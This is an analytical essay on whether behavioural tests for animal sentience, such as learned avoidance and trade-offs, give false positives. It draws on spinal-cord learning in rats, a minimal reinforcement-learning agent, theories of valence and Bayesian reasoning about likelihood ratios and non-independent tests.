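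The isolated spinal cord can also learn that one stimulus predicts another. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on animals with severed cords in which weak stimulation of one nerve in the leg came just before strong stimulation of another. The weak stimulation came to lift the leg more strongly than it did in animals that received the same stimuli unpaired. The cord did not learn when the strong stimulation came first, and the learned response faded when the weak stimulation repeatedly came alone. In related experiments on rats, the cord learned less about a signal if that signal had already occurred without consequences, or if a more noticeable signal came at the same time. Psychologists have traditionally explained both effects by attention.

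Single-celled organisms may do something similar. *Paramecia* that received vibrations together with shocks began to jerk backwards at the vibration alone, and a related organism learned to avoid bright places where it had received shocks. The evidence for plants is much weaker. In one experiment, pea seedlings seemed to learn to grow towards a breeze that predicted light, but the result did not replicate. Draguhn and colleagues say that nobody has shown learned place avoidance in a plant.

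Experimenters can flash an image and immediately cover it with another, so that a person reports never having seen the first. If a shock follows the hidden image often enough, the person begins to sweat slightly when the image appears. People also learn to associate stimuli while asleep.

It is less clear whether people can learn what to do from cues they cannot see. In a 2008 experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues, hidden images signalled whether pressing a button would win or lose money, and people learned to press more often for the winning images. Some later studies failed to find the effect. Participants in the 2008 experiment had also received instructions about the button and could see how much they had won or lost, so the experiment does not show that a reward can teach an action without being felt.

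In an experiment that comes closer to that question, people adjusted the temperature of a surface touching their hand and tried to keep it constant, while the apparatus secretly rewarded or punished them with small changes in temperature. This taught them, for example, to tolerate more heat. They did not realise that they were learning, and they learned equally well whether or not they could report the changes.

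### A spinal cord that learns to keep a leg up

The best-studied case of learning from consequences without the brain's involvement is in rats whose spinal cords have been cut in the upper back. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes an apparatus in which the rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw. When the leg is down, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit. A computer then sends a shock to a muscle in the leg, which makes the leg lift and breaks the circuit.

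Experimenters test the rats in groups of three. The "master" rat receives a shock whenever its leg is down. The "yoked" rat receives a shock whenever the master does, regardless of its own leg position, and the third rat receives none. During a 30-minute session, the master holds its leg up for longer and longer, but the yoked rat does not, although each shock makes its leg lift too. Since both receive the same shocks, the difference must come from the relation between shock and leg position.

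The experience has lasting effects. In *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, all three groups of rats later receive shocks that depend on their own leg position. The masters learn faster than the rats that had no shocks, while the yoked rats fail to learn at all. According to *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury*, a second research group has also produced this learning.

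Grau and colleagues report that six minutes of uncontrollable shock can prevent a spinal cord from learning a day later, even if the shocks went to the tail. Intact animals show a similar deficit, called learned helplessness. The spinal result makes it risky to infer from this deficit alone that the animals have given up hope.

Some of what the master learns lies outside the spinal cord, in a strengthened junction between nerve and muscle. After half an hour of training, Grau's team could cut the nerve to the muscle, or remove the part of the cord needed for learning, and the leg still stayed up for longer.

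### Adjusting an old response and learning a new one

A rat with a severed spinal cord lifts its leg when shocked even before training, and training only changes how long the leg stays up. Mason and Lavery call this instrumental learning, in which the consequences of an innate response change its form or timing. They reserve "operant learning" for cases in which an animal learns an arbitrary response and many different actions can be trained with many different rewards. Others often use the two terms interchangeably.

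Most of what decerebrate animals learn is instrumental in this narrow sense. Rats placed head-down on a slope normally turn to face uphill, but decerebrate rats learned not to turn when turning brought a shock to the tail. Decerebrate pigeons learned to direct their pecking at a key, and to peck according to whether a light signalled food, but pigeons already peck without training. Decerebrate duck embryos learned to bend their feet to avoid shocks to their wings. This response looks more arbitrary, though it may only be a modified reflex.

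In another experiment, rats had to learn to climb onto a platform to escape from a tank of water. Decerebrate rats failed, but decorticate rats, which still had a thalamus, succeeded. Paralysis does not explain the failure, because in *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978), Grill and Norgren found that decerebrate rats ran, jumped and climbed with good coordination when someone pinched their tails or squirted water on their fur. When left alone, they only groomed. The rats in the escape experiment may therefore have failed because they tried too few actions to discover what worked, rather than because they lacked feeling.

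In a second failure, Grill and Norgren's decerebrate rats did not learn to reject a new taste that repeatedly came before illness, as intact rats do. This learning does not seem to require the rat to feel sick, since Mason and Lavery cite experiments in which rats learned to avoid a flavour even though they were under anaesthesia when they were made ill. The decerebrate rats had probably lost tissue that the learning needs, whether or not that tissue also produces feelings. The same may be true of the platform.

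The line between the two kinds of learning is also open to dispute. Grau and colleagues argue that even a rat pressing a bar for food builds on things it already tends to do, and that supposedly neutral signals usually have some effect before training. They accept that the spinal cord can learn far fewer things than the brain, but consider this a difference of degree. If they are right, anyone using operant learning as a test for sentience would need to specify how arbitrary an action has to be to count.

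Fish can learn fairly arbitrary actions for rewards. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival. Mason and Lavery would count this as evidence of sentience if operant learning requires consciously felt rewards, but nobody has established that it does.

They are stricter about place learning, arguing that a fish that avoids the site of a shock, or returns to where it received a painkiller, may be showing only Pavlovian conditioning, which also occurs in their unaware subjects. This is plausible, but the experiments they cite on decerebrate and spinal animals involve blinks, limb movements and similar responses. None of these animals chose between two chambers hours after an injection, as Crook's octopuses did. Excluding the octopuses' behaviour as evidence therefore requires the further assumption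 that no Pavlovian learning needs awareness.

### How the biological cases differ from the agent

The six-number agent can imitate the master rat. If one of its places stands for "leg down", with a harm of 4, and the other for "leg up", with none, the agent chooses "leg up" 88% of the time after a single shock, just as it chose between the octopuses' two chambers. It does not imitate the yoked rat, whose spinal cord can remain unable to learn for a day. After many shocks in both positions, the agent stores a harm of 4 for each. Once the shocks come only when the leg is down, one visit to "leg up" halves the harm stored for that position to 2, and the agent again chooses "leg up" 88% of the time.

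Mason and Lavery hope to find signs of sentience in the learning of arbitrary actions, and the agent does this better than the spinal cord. Its two options could stand for pressing a lever and swimming through a hoop, and it would learn either equally fast, whether to get food or to avoid harm. It cannot invent an action that its programmer left out, but every action on its list is arbitrary. A criterion that requires arbitrary actions might therefore exclude spinal cords and still admit a very short program.

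The two kinds of case also answer different objections. A decerebrate rat has the nociceptors, neurons and ancestry of a sentient animal, so nobody can dismiss its behaviour as an imitation by something of a different kind. This makes it the better reply to someone who thinks that an animal licking a wound must be in pain. But it is harder to be sure that the rat feels nothing, because it has so much in common with sentient animals.

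A cut spinal cord might also have acquired its abilities from the brain before the cut. Jonathan Wolpaw rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for changing the strength of a spinal reflex, and the change remained after he cut the cord above the part that controls the reflex. The cord had kept what a sentient animal learned. Grau's rats are better evidence that the cord itself can learn, because their training began after the cut.

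## The argument from minimal agents, and whether they could feel

Cases like the six-number agent suggest an argument against the behavioural criteria:

1. A minimal agent meets a behavioural criterion for sentience.
2. The minimal agent is not sentient.
3. If something that is not sentient meets a criterion, then meeting that criterion is no evidence of sentience.

If all three premises are true, the criterion fails for crabs and octopuses as much as for programs. Premise 3 is about how much a false positive should count, which is separate from what the agent does and whether it feels.

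Premise 1 is true of some criteria but not others. The six-number agent meets the criterion for associative learning and makes trade-offs, but it is debatable whether it values pain relief, and it cannot tend a wound. The worm makes trade-offs using a circuit of a few neurons, which supports premise 1 in a living animal. Solms and colleagues argue that their agent can display a hedonic place preference, which is not one of the eight criteria.

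Premise 1 seems to hold for associative learning, and probably for trade-offs. A critic might object that nothing is noxious to a program, because a number cannot injure it. But a kick can damage a machine, and Grey Walter's tortoise learned to retreat from a whistle that came before a kick.

### Does a known mechanism rule out feeling?

The usual reason given for premise 2 is that we know everything about how the agent works. Its behaviour follows from six stored numbers, two body signals and two formulas, which fully explain the percentages without assuming that the harm hurts. Nobody knows the whole mechanism behind a crab's choices, so felt pain could still be part of the explanation for them.

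Some people think no further argument is needed. Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes the writer Ted Chiang, who argues that we don't have to understand consciousness fully to be sure that certain things lack it, and gives the transcript of a conversation with a language model as an example. That attitude is sensible for a stone, but the agent is a harder case because it does something that researchers count as evidence of feeling in animals. Anyone who is sure that the agent feels nothing should be able to say what outweighs that evidence.

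Knowing how a minimal agent works does not outweigh the behavioural evidence that it could feel. Tomasik points out that any single operation of a brain also "looks totally trivial", since it consists of some neurons triggering others. People would still feel pain even if neuroscientists had traced every circuit behind it.

Brown and Birch likewise refused to rule out sentience in the nematode, even though biologists have traced the circuit behind its trade-offs. If knowing the worm's three-neuron circuit does not rule out feeling, neither does knowing the program's two formulas. One can still treat the two differently because the worm is alive and has a nervous system, but then premise 2 rests on those facts and very little on the program's simplicity.

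A better reason to doubt that the agent feels is that it has no anatomical or ancestral connection to a known case of feeling. People know from their own case that a human brain produces feelings, and other animals resemble humans to varying degrees in anatomy and ancestry. The agent's behaviour is the only evidence that it feels, and a programmer can produce that behaviour with ordinary arithmetic that nobody had previously associated with feeling. This makes it unlikely that the agent feels anything, but does not rule it out.

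### Tomasik's graded view

Tomasik thinks that simple learning programs are very slightly sentient and deserve a very small amount of moral concern. He argues that if the mind is physical, "conscious" is a word for a cluster of processes, much as "table" is a word for a cluster of objects, rather than for an extra ingredient that a system either has or lacks. People apply the word most readily to something that adapts, learns, has a brain and can talk about its inner life, and a system with only some of these features is a weaker example. Tomasik adds that if sentience had appeared all at once in evolution, two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, even though brains change little from one generation to the next.

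Tomasik tests the view on tiny programs. One stores its mood as the word "happy" or "sad" and checks this word before choosing to smile or cry. In a crude sense it reflects on its own emotions, but Tomasik would not call it appreciably conscious. Another program controls a robot that measures light, temperature and energy. The program broadcasts the reading that departs furthest from its usual level to the rest of its code, which learns from it, stores it and can report it later. This robot fits the outline of global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it is made available throughout the brain. Tomasik considers the robot marginally sentient, though most people would say it feels nothing.

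He also tries to estimate how much such programs matter. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, and he suggests that each update to what it has learned might matter thousands of times more than an update in a learning program, though he admits he made this number up. Computers perform updates much faster than flies do, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might together matter about as much as one insect. Someone who thinks sentience is all or nothing can replace the small degree of sentience with a small probability of it and reach a similar practical conclusion.

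On Tomasik's view, premise 2 is false, but only just. His argument is weakest where it infers from a blurred boundary that simple systems are slightly sentient. "Bald" has no sharp boundary either, but someone with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. The point about parents and children shows at most that there was no sudden jump, so some systems could still be clearly non-sentient.

It is also hard to limit what the view covers. Tomasik gives some weight to programs that pursue goals without learning, and he extends the reasoning to proteins that fold into a low-energy shape, though the weight there could be "exceedingly minuscule". Many people would take this as a reason to reject the view. Steve Torrance, whom Tomasik quotes, makes the more basic objection that whether I am conscious is a fact I know, and that it does not depend on how anyone else classifies me. Tomasik replies that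 there is no hard distinction between the first-person and third-person viewpoints. If Torrance is right, deciding how to use the word "conscious" cannot settle whether the agent feels, but Tomasik's fallback argument from a small probability still stands.

### Does learning from harm require feeling it?

In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) rejects premise 2. On Berg's theory, valence is the same thing as goal-relative prediction error, the signal of whether an outcome was better or worse than expected in relation to a goal. Berg holds that a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target, feels nothing because its rule never changes, but that a simple reinforcement-learning program has a minimal kind of consciousness, comparable to that of simple organisms, because it does change its rule.

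The first of Berg's two main arguments compares feeling with heat. Scientists stopped treating heat and molecular motion as two separate things because molecular motion alone was enough to explain the evidence. Berg thinks we should likewise treat evaluation and valence as one thing unless there is a reason to separate them, since both can be positive or negative, vary in strength and guide learning. The second argument is that a system which registers an outcome as bad and uses this to avoid it already fits the description of a system with negative valence, so there is no separate valence that could be removed from it.

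The second argument depends on the word "bad". The six-number agent's error after a harmful visit is n − N, the harm it met minus the harm it expected. A positive error raises N and a negative one lowers it. One can describe this fully as a number going up or down, without calling anything bad. Telephone echo cancellers also continually adjust themselves using a signed error, so by Berg's reasoning they should feel something too.

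Contrary to the comparison with heat, there seems to be a reason to separate evaluation from feeling. In one experiment that Mason and Lavery collected, small temperature changes served as rewards and punishments, and people learned from them equally well whether or not they could report them. Berg could reply that some part of the nervous system felt the changes without the person knowing. Tomasik similarly thinks that subsystems of the brain may be conscious "to themselves". But this reply makes the theory very hard to test, since no report could count against it.

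Premise 2 could be true because the agent has nothing like valence, or because it has something like valence without being conscious. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) uses "functional valence" for states that have the causes and effects of pleasant or unpleasant states, whether or not anyone experiences them. Williams notes that it is unclear which of these causes and effects are essential and which are peculiar to humans.

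Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, proposes an answer. A valenced experience has to satisfy these conditions:

- It picks out something present or imagined, such as an action, a state or a stimulus. A stone in your shoe feels bad while you are standing on it.
- It motivates an action that amounts to evaluating that thing, such as withdrawing from it or learning to avoid it. If past training simply makes you turn left at a junction, turning left does not evaluate the junction.
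- It feeds into further cognition instead of causing an action directly. Butlin marks this condition as tentative.
- It is conscious.

Butlin applies these conditions to several artificial systems. In one common kind of training, a neural network processes an input and acts, and its connections are then adjusted according to the reward. The reward arrives too late to affect how the network processes that input. Butlin assumes that a valenced experience of the input would have to occur during the processing, so he concludes that the network has none. DQN, a program that learned to play video games, outputs a value for each possible action. Butlin considers these values more like feelings of motivation, because they are the end of the evaluation and feed into nothing further. The network that evaluated board positions for AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is a better candidate for valenced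 experience. It rated simulated future positions, and the ratings made the program more or less likely to choose moves that led to them.

The six-number agent comes closer to meeting these conditions than one might expect. Its total value for a place, U, resembles the output of DQN. But the harm stored for L is more like AlphaGo's rating of a position, since it concerns a place where the agent might go, is used in a further calculation and makes the agent less likely to go there. It is debatable whether one subtraction counts as further cognition. If it does, the agent meets every condition for valenced experience except the last, and Butlin deliberately leaves open what makes a state conscious.

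A stricter requirement for valence would exclude the agent without settling whether it is conscious. According to *A mesa-optimization perspective on AI valence*, valence is the form in which an outer learning process's evaluations reach an inner process that does its own optimising. In humans, evolution is the outer process and has supplied our instincts. The six-number agent has no inner optimiser, so on this view it has no valence. The author now claims only that the requirement is necessary, not that it is sufficient, which still excludes the agent.

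### The zero-point problem

Even if the agent had feelings, it would be hard to say whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. The earlier test, in which L contains a harm of 4 and R contains nothing, can show why. We make a second version of the agent by subtracting 10 from every harm it meets and from both starting values. After three visits to L, with no food or injury involved, the two versions compare as follows.

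| | Original: L | Original: R | Shifted: L | Shifted: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm met on each visit | 4 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Stored harm at the start | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Stored harm after three visits to L | 3.5 | 0 | −6.5 | −10 |
| Value of the place, U | −3.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Chance of choosing it | 3% | 97% | 3% | 97% |

The original agent seems to be avoiding something bad. In the shifted agent both places have positive values, so it seems to prefer something very good to something fairly good. Their choices are identical, and they will remain identical however long the experiment lasts. If c is the constant subtracted, the learning rule gives

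(N − c) + ½[(n − c) − (N − c)] = N + ½(n − N) − c

so the shifted agent's stored harm is always exactly c below the original's. The choice formula uses only the difference between the places, and c cancels out. The same is true of food. Adding a constant k to every food outcome and both starting values raises the value of each place by hk, which does not affect the choice. It is also true of the stored relief.

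The starting values also have to change. If they stayed at 0, one visit to L would lower its stored harm to −3, and the agent would then choose L 95% of the time because it would not yet have learned that R was even better.

Tomasik raises this problem for learning programs in general. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that a robot whose rewards had all been made positive in this way would still yell for help when injured, so it seems the pain would remain. Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, explores how to improve an artificial agent's experiences, if it has any, and encounters the same problem. If an agent felt better the more reward it received, a programmer could make it feel better by adding a large constant to every reward and subtracting it again whenever the program used the number. Thomas considers this merely a change of representation. The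 same eight binary digits in a computer's memory can stand for 164, −36 or 37, depending on the convention for reading them, and it would be strange if an agent's happiness depended on the convention. The same trick works if feeling is supposed to depend on prediction errors instead of rewards.

One way to find a zero is to ask whether the agent would rather have an experience than have nothing. Suppose the agent can also switch itself off, an option with a fixed value of 0. With the choice formula extended to three options, the original agent switches itself off 49% of the time, and the shifted agent does so about once in 23,000 choices. But the programmer chose the value of switching off, and the agent can never correct it by experience, because it learns nothing afterwards. If that value also rises by 10, the difference in behaviour disappears. Tomasik also objects that he would still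 feel the difference between pleasure and pain if he knew exactly when he would die.

He finds it more plausible that bad experiences are those an agent avoids and good ones those it seeks, but admits that the distinction is often unclear. When there are only two places, L and R, avoiding L is the same as seeking R. Animals may have separate brain systems for approach and avoidance, which would help to tell the two apart. The six-number agent does have separate stores for food and harm, and hunger multiplies only one of them. This difference does not make one store pleasant and the other unpleasant, because one could relabel the shifted harm as "comfort", reverse its sign and add it instead of subtracting it, and the agent would work as before.

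Thomas's most promising idea is to measure how much an outcome makes the agent more or less likely to repeat what it did. The change of representation does not affect this measure. With or without the shift, one visit to a harm of 4 lowers the agent's chance of choosing L from 50% to 12%, so the visit counts as negative. But once the agent has fully learned to expect a harm of 4, another visit leaves that chance unchanged and counts as neutral. If the harm then falls to 2, the visit counts as positive. The measure therefore detects whether things went better than expected, not whether they went well. Thomas does not claim to have found a satisfying measure.

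Berg's theory has trouble at the same point, even though the error n − N is the same in both versions of the agent. Berg also says that an agent can feel bad when it receives a penalty it fully expected, because the penalty thwarts a goal. The error in that case is zero, so the badness has to come from the distance between the outcome and the goal. The six-number agent has no stored goal to measure that distance from.

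None of this proves that the agent lacks valence. Someone who chooses a filling over an extraction, or cake over biscuits, shows only which option they prefer, even though the first choice is between unpleasant things and the second between pleasant ones. Choice is therefore a poor measure of whether a state is good or bad even in humans, who plainly have valenced states. The same is true in animals. Crook's octopuses avoided the chamber where they had been with acid in an arm, which suggests that acid is worse than an octopus's normal state. But the normal state could itself be unpleasant, or so pleasant that the acid only makes it less pleasant.

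The problem is nevertheless worse for the agent than for the octopus. Researchers can study how an octopus tends a wound or what happens in its nerves, as well as its choices, to look for something that distinguishes a bad state from a less good one. In the agent there is nothing more to find, because the shift preserves everything it computes. If it had feelings, nothing about how it works would determine whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. They might only be better or worse than one another, with no zero, but that would be a doubtful case of sentience, defined here as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The zero-point problem is therefore some evidence for premise 2, and better evidence than the fact that the mechanism is known.

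Finding a zero by experiment would not settle whether an agent can feel, either. Williams discusses a study by Ren and colleagues, who fitted a scale to language models' stated preferences among conversations and used a technique to locate an absolute zero on it, so that they could label some conversations positive and others negative. Williams argues that such methods do not adequately separate valence from mere preferences and value judgements.

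### A neural network made of goats

In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), de Wynter makes a related argument about language models by building a simple neural network inside a strategy video game. The network is a perceptron, described on de Wynter's page *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*. It has two inputs, each with a stored weight. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. Two gates each check whether one input matches its weight, and a third outputs 1 only if both match. With both weights set to 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. De Wynter has also designed a circuit that adjusts the weights, and the paper proves that the game could in principle carry out any computation.

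A language model could therefore run on goats too. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* reports another of de Wynter's examples, in which the 667,000 people of Greater Boston text each other the steps of the calculation. They would produce the same answers as the language model, but few people would say that Boston felt empathy or fear. De Wynter concludes that such attributions depend partly on how a system is presented, and that researchers need explicit criteria for measuring them.

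De Wynter's argument keeps the computation the same and changes what carries it out, whereas the argument from minimal agents reduces the computation while keeping the behaviour. It also does not need anything like premise 2, because De Wynter takes no position on whether language models have human-like attributes. De Wynter mainly criticises circular reasoning, in which researchers assume that a model has some trait and then interpret an experiment as showing it.

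The goats can still give people who reject premise 2 a reason to reconsider. Anyone can run the six-number agent with a pencil and paper. If the agent feels a harm of 4, then it seems that something feels a harm of 4 whenever a reader works through the table above, which is very hard to believe. But the same intuition would apply to someone who calculated every step of a human brain's activity on paper. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state depends on what it does and not on what it is made of, already reject the intuition in that case. The pencil-and-paper example therefore makes premise 2 more convincing mainly to people who already doubt that computation is enough for feeling.

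### How much confidence premise 2 deserves

One can reasonably be well over 90% confident that the six-number agent is not sentient. It has no connection to a known case of feeling, nothing in it determines whether a state is good or bad, and the theories that imply it feels also imply that systems such as echo cancellers feel. Complete certainty would require a theory of consciousness that nobody has. It is harder to be confident about more elaborate agents, so a critic of the criteria should use the simplest agent that meets them.

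The confidence has to come from something other than the behaviour, because the value of that behaviour as evidence is in dispute. A defender of the criteria therefore cannot reject premise 2 on the ground that the agent learns to avoid harm, but could appeal to Berg's theory of learning or Tomasik's view of consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a more general reason, a stance called "simple valence". On this stance, representations of good and bad are particularly strong evidence of consciousness, because assigning value is central to choosing actions. But the paper also describes the "gaming problem", in which designers make a system appear to have valenced experiences that it lacks.

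Rejecting premise 2 avoids the argument's conclusion, since the agent is then not a false positive, but it makes the criteria much less useful. If Berg is right, learned avoidance is conclusive evidence of sentience, and it makes no difference whether an animal meets one criterion or eight. Spinal cords that learn to hold up a leg would be sentient too. If Tomasik is right, almost everything that pursues a goal is sentient to some degree, and the important question is how much, which the eight criteria were not designed to measure. Defra wanted to know which animals to protect, and a test that a pencil-and-paper calculation can pass would not help it decide.

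## How much a false positive weakens a criterion

A criterion can have false positives and still be evidence of sentience. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though street-cleaning lorries also wet pavements, because rain is the more common cause. Premise 3 of the argument from minimal agents is that any false positive disqualifies a criterion. That would be true if meeting a criterion were supposed to guarantee sentience, but the criteria are only meant to be evidence of it, and as a claim about evidence the premise is false. False positives do weaken evidence, though, and enough of them can make it worthless.

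*Assessing tests of animal consciousness* (Dung, 2022) gives a reason to take even one counterexample seriously if it comes from humans. Many people infer feeling in animals from the principle "same effect, same cause". If pain makes people do something, the simplest assumption is that pain makes animals do it too. Dung argues that this works only if the behaviour always has a conscious cause in humans. If people sometimes do it unconsciously, the behaviour already has two kinds of cause, and choosing the conscious one for the animal is no simpler. I agree, but one cause could still be much more likely than the other, as with the rain and lorries that wet the pavement. People can see how often each of those wets the street, but nobody can see how often unfelt processes make crabs avoid a place.

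### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a test depends on two pass rates:

likelihood ratio = (chance of passing if sentient) / (chance of passing if not sentient)

The odds of sentience after a pass are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sentient agent passes divided by the probability that a non-sentient agent passes. A pass is evidence of sentience whenever this ratio is above 1.

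As an invented example, suppose that 20 out of 100 species are sentient, and that 90% of the sentient species and 30% of the others pass a test. Then 18 sentient species and 24 others pass, so a species that passes has an 18 in 42 chance of being sentient, or 43%. Sentient species are three times as likely to pass as the others, so passing triples the odds that a species is sentient, from 1:4 to 3:4.

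Now suppose that simple mechanisms for the behaviour are widespread, and 80% of the non-sentient species pass. Then 18 sentient species and 64 others pass, and passing raises the probability that a species is sentient only from 20% to 22%. A pass is now very weak evidence of sentience, although sentient species pass as often as before.

How much a pass raises the probability of sentience also depends on the starting probability. Seth and Dienes (2017), in *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, discuss an experiment on conditioned place avoidance and suggest that evidence about the nervous system should set the starting probability. The same result might then be enough evidence of sentience in an octopus but not in a nautilus. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a pass raises a starting probability of 50% to 75%, but one of 5% to only 14%. They answer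 the objection that starting probabilities are subjective by arguing that stating them openly lets other people criticise them.

Nobody knows the real pass rates. Crump and colleagues decline to give their criteria numerical weights because experts disagree about which are strongest and don't know how much stronger one is than another. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) put numbers into a model of this kind to assess whether current language models are conscious. The probability ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how they read the evidence and which theories they favoured. They present this range to show how much the result depends on the assumptions, not as an estimate. The arithmetic is more useful for seeing how a false positive should change someone's confidence than for deciding whether crabs are sentient.

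### Several tests, one mechanism

A defender of the criteria can reply that several passes together can be strong evidence even if each one is weak. With the original rates of 90% and 30%, three independent passes multiply the odds of sentience by 27 and raise its probability from 20% to 87%. Out of 1,000 species, 200 of them sentient, about 146 of the sentient species and about 22 of the others would pass all three tests.

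Suppose instead that a single mechanism produces all three behaviours, so that any species that passes one test passes them all. Then 180 sentient species and 240 others pass all three, and the probability that a species with three passes is sentient is 43%, the same as after one pass. Someone who wrongly treated the tests as independent would be 87% confident. This error is less obvious than a high false-positive rate, because each test looks sound on its own.

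With only its learning rule and a stored harm value for each place, the six-number agent can avoid a place where it was harmed, change its preference when the harm moves, and choose the chamber with lidocaine. An experimenter who tested these separately would record three passes, all produced by the same learning rule.

Trade-offs are partly separate, since the agent still makes them when its learning is removed. If avoidance and pain relief shared one mechanism and trade-offs had another, passing all three criteria would count as two passes and give 69%. This figure assumes that non-sentient animals with one mechanism are no more likely than other non-sentient animals to have the second. This is doubtful, because the nematode has both and may not be sentient.

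*ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) describes a similar case in a deliberately small artificial agent. Disabling parts of the agent showed that one component caused its stable preference for scenic surroundings, systematic scanning during exploratory play, and lingering caution. This component let a stand-in for emotion influence the agent's choices. A separate feedback loop made the agent's response outlast the stimulus. The paper does not treat any of this as evidence of consciousness, and recommends inspecting the mechanism as well as testing behaviour.

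The eight criteria overlap in similar ways. Irvine (2022), in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience*, traces the connections:

- An animal with pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions must have both nociceptors and such regions, so the third criterion includes the first two.
- Animals with nociceptors always seem to have a system for damping them, so they meet a weak version of the criterion about drugs almost automatically.
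- Learning to take a painkiller, or to prefer the place that supplies it, is associative learning.
- Putting a painkiller ahead of food is a simple kind of trade-off.

Irvine concludes that trade-offs provide much of the evidence, and that independent evidence has to come from demanding forms of self-protection and learning. Yet three neurons can be enough to produce a trade-off. Dung adds that integrative brain regions, the pathways to them and trade-offs all count as evidence for the same reason, which is that consciousness seems to involve bringing information together. These three criteria therefore "stand and fall together". If an animal can meet one of them without being conscious, it might well meet all three.

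Crump and colleagues say that the longer the list of criteria, the harder it is to keep them independent. They still prefer a longer list, because experts disagree about the best markers and because researchers may have tested a little-studied species on only a few of them. These are good reasons to keep many criteria, but they do not justify treating each pass as independent evidence.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* offers a way to limit the double counting. The model has 206 indicators, but they affect the probability of consciousness only through 20 broader features, such as intelligence or self-modelling. Any number of intelligence indicators can at most make it certain that a system is intelligent. In a similar model for animals, the tests of place avoidance, reversal and pain relief could all be indicators of one feature, learning about harm. Someone would still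 have to judge how strongly that feature indicates sentience.

### Which false positives count against crabs

A drop of cola can turn a lateral flow test for Covid positive. The test is still useful, because its usefulness depends on how often it is wrong about the people who take it, and their samples do not normally contain cola.

Bayne, Seth and colleagues make the same point about specificity in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. A test is specific when it gives few false positives, and it can be specific in one population but useless in another. For example, following commands is good evidence that an unresponsive patient is conscious, but not that an AI system is.

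For crabs, the relevant false-positive rate is the rate among non-sentient animals that might plausibly be in a crab's position. The six-number agent is not such an animal, so even a million copies of it would not change that rate. Dung therefore does not regard machines built to pass a test as strong evidence against using it on animals, since an ingenious enough designer can make a machine pass almost any test.

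A program can still affect conclusions about crabs indirectly, by showing that a simpler mechanism than anyone thought can produce a behaviour. If crabs probably use a similar mechanism, or if evolution could easily have produced one in animals like them, the estimated pass rate among non-sentient animals should go up. Someone who thinks this rate is equally likely to be 30% or 80% should use the average, 55%, and one pass would then raise the probability of sentience from 20% to 29%.

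The agent's learning rule, temporal-difference learning, deserves some weight here because researchers use it to model learning in real animals, and dopamine neurons in mammals behave much as it predicts. But this also means sentient animals probably use something similar. Finding the rule in a crab would make the crab's learned avoidance weaker evidence of sentience, but it wouldn't be evidence that the crab feels nothing.

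The nematode has neurons, so it is a closer match for a crab than the six-number agent is, but using it as a false positive assumes that it is not sentient. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik object that this is circular, because the tests were supposed to tell us which animals are conscious. They would rely on intuition only in clear cases, such as awake adult humans, who are conscious, and shoes and socks, which are not. The six-number agent is closer than the nematode to a clear case of something that isn't conscious, so it is a more secure false positive but a poorer guide to crabs.

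### Looking for clusters of abilities

If nobody can measure the false-positive rate directly, researchers can still check the tests against one another. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, proposes starting with humans, who can report what they experience. The working assumption is that perceiving something consciously makes a cluster of abilities easier, and Birch discusses three candidates for that cluster.

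One is trace conditioning, in which a gap separates a signal from what it predicts. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people heard a tone and then felt a puff of air at the eye. When the tone and the puff overlapped, people learned to blink at the tone even if a distracting task had kept them from noticing the connection. When there was a gap, only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Two other teams replicated the result for the gap, but one found that awareness also helped when the stimuli overlapped. However, Dung notes that some of Mason and Lavery's presumably unaware subjects manage forms of trace conditioning.

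Another candidate is rapid reversal learning. In a study by Eoin Travers and colleagues, arrowheads on a screen predicted where a target would appear, and the relation later reversed. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within 100 trials, but those who were shown arrowheads masked by another image did not. The third candidate, learning associations between different senses, has weaker support. One study found that people could connect sights and sounds without being aware of either, though Birch suspects that some participants heard the sounds but didn't recognise them as words.

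The next step would be to look for the cluster in an animal such as a bee, but finding it wouldn't be enough, because one learning rule can produce the cluster too. The six-number agent already copes with reversals. Its places could equally stand for sights or sounds, so it could connect the senses without any change. With temporal-difference learning and an extra state for "the light has just gone off", it could also bridge a gap in time.

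Birch therefore also asks whether the abilities disappear together. Masking a stimulus should stop a bee from learning across time gaps, across senses and through rapid reversals, but leave simpler learning intact, as it seems to in humans. The agent would not show this pattern, because hiding a signal from it would stop all its learning about that signal, including the simplest kind. A programmer could add a second, cruder way to learn from masked signals, but would have to do so deliberately.

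Wanting tests to agree with one another is compatible with worrying that they are not independent. If sentience produces several abilities, they will tend to occur together across species, because sentient species will have most of them and other species few. The tests provide less combined evidence when non-sentient species that pass one also tend to pass the others. Agreement between tests shows that the abilities probably have a common cause, but not that the cause is sentience, so the comparison with conscious and unconscious humans is very important.

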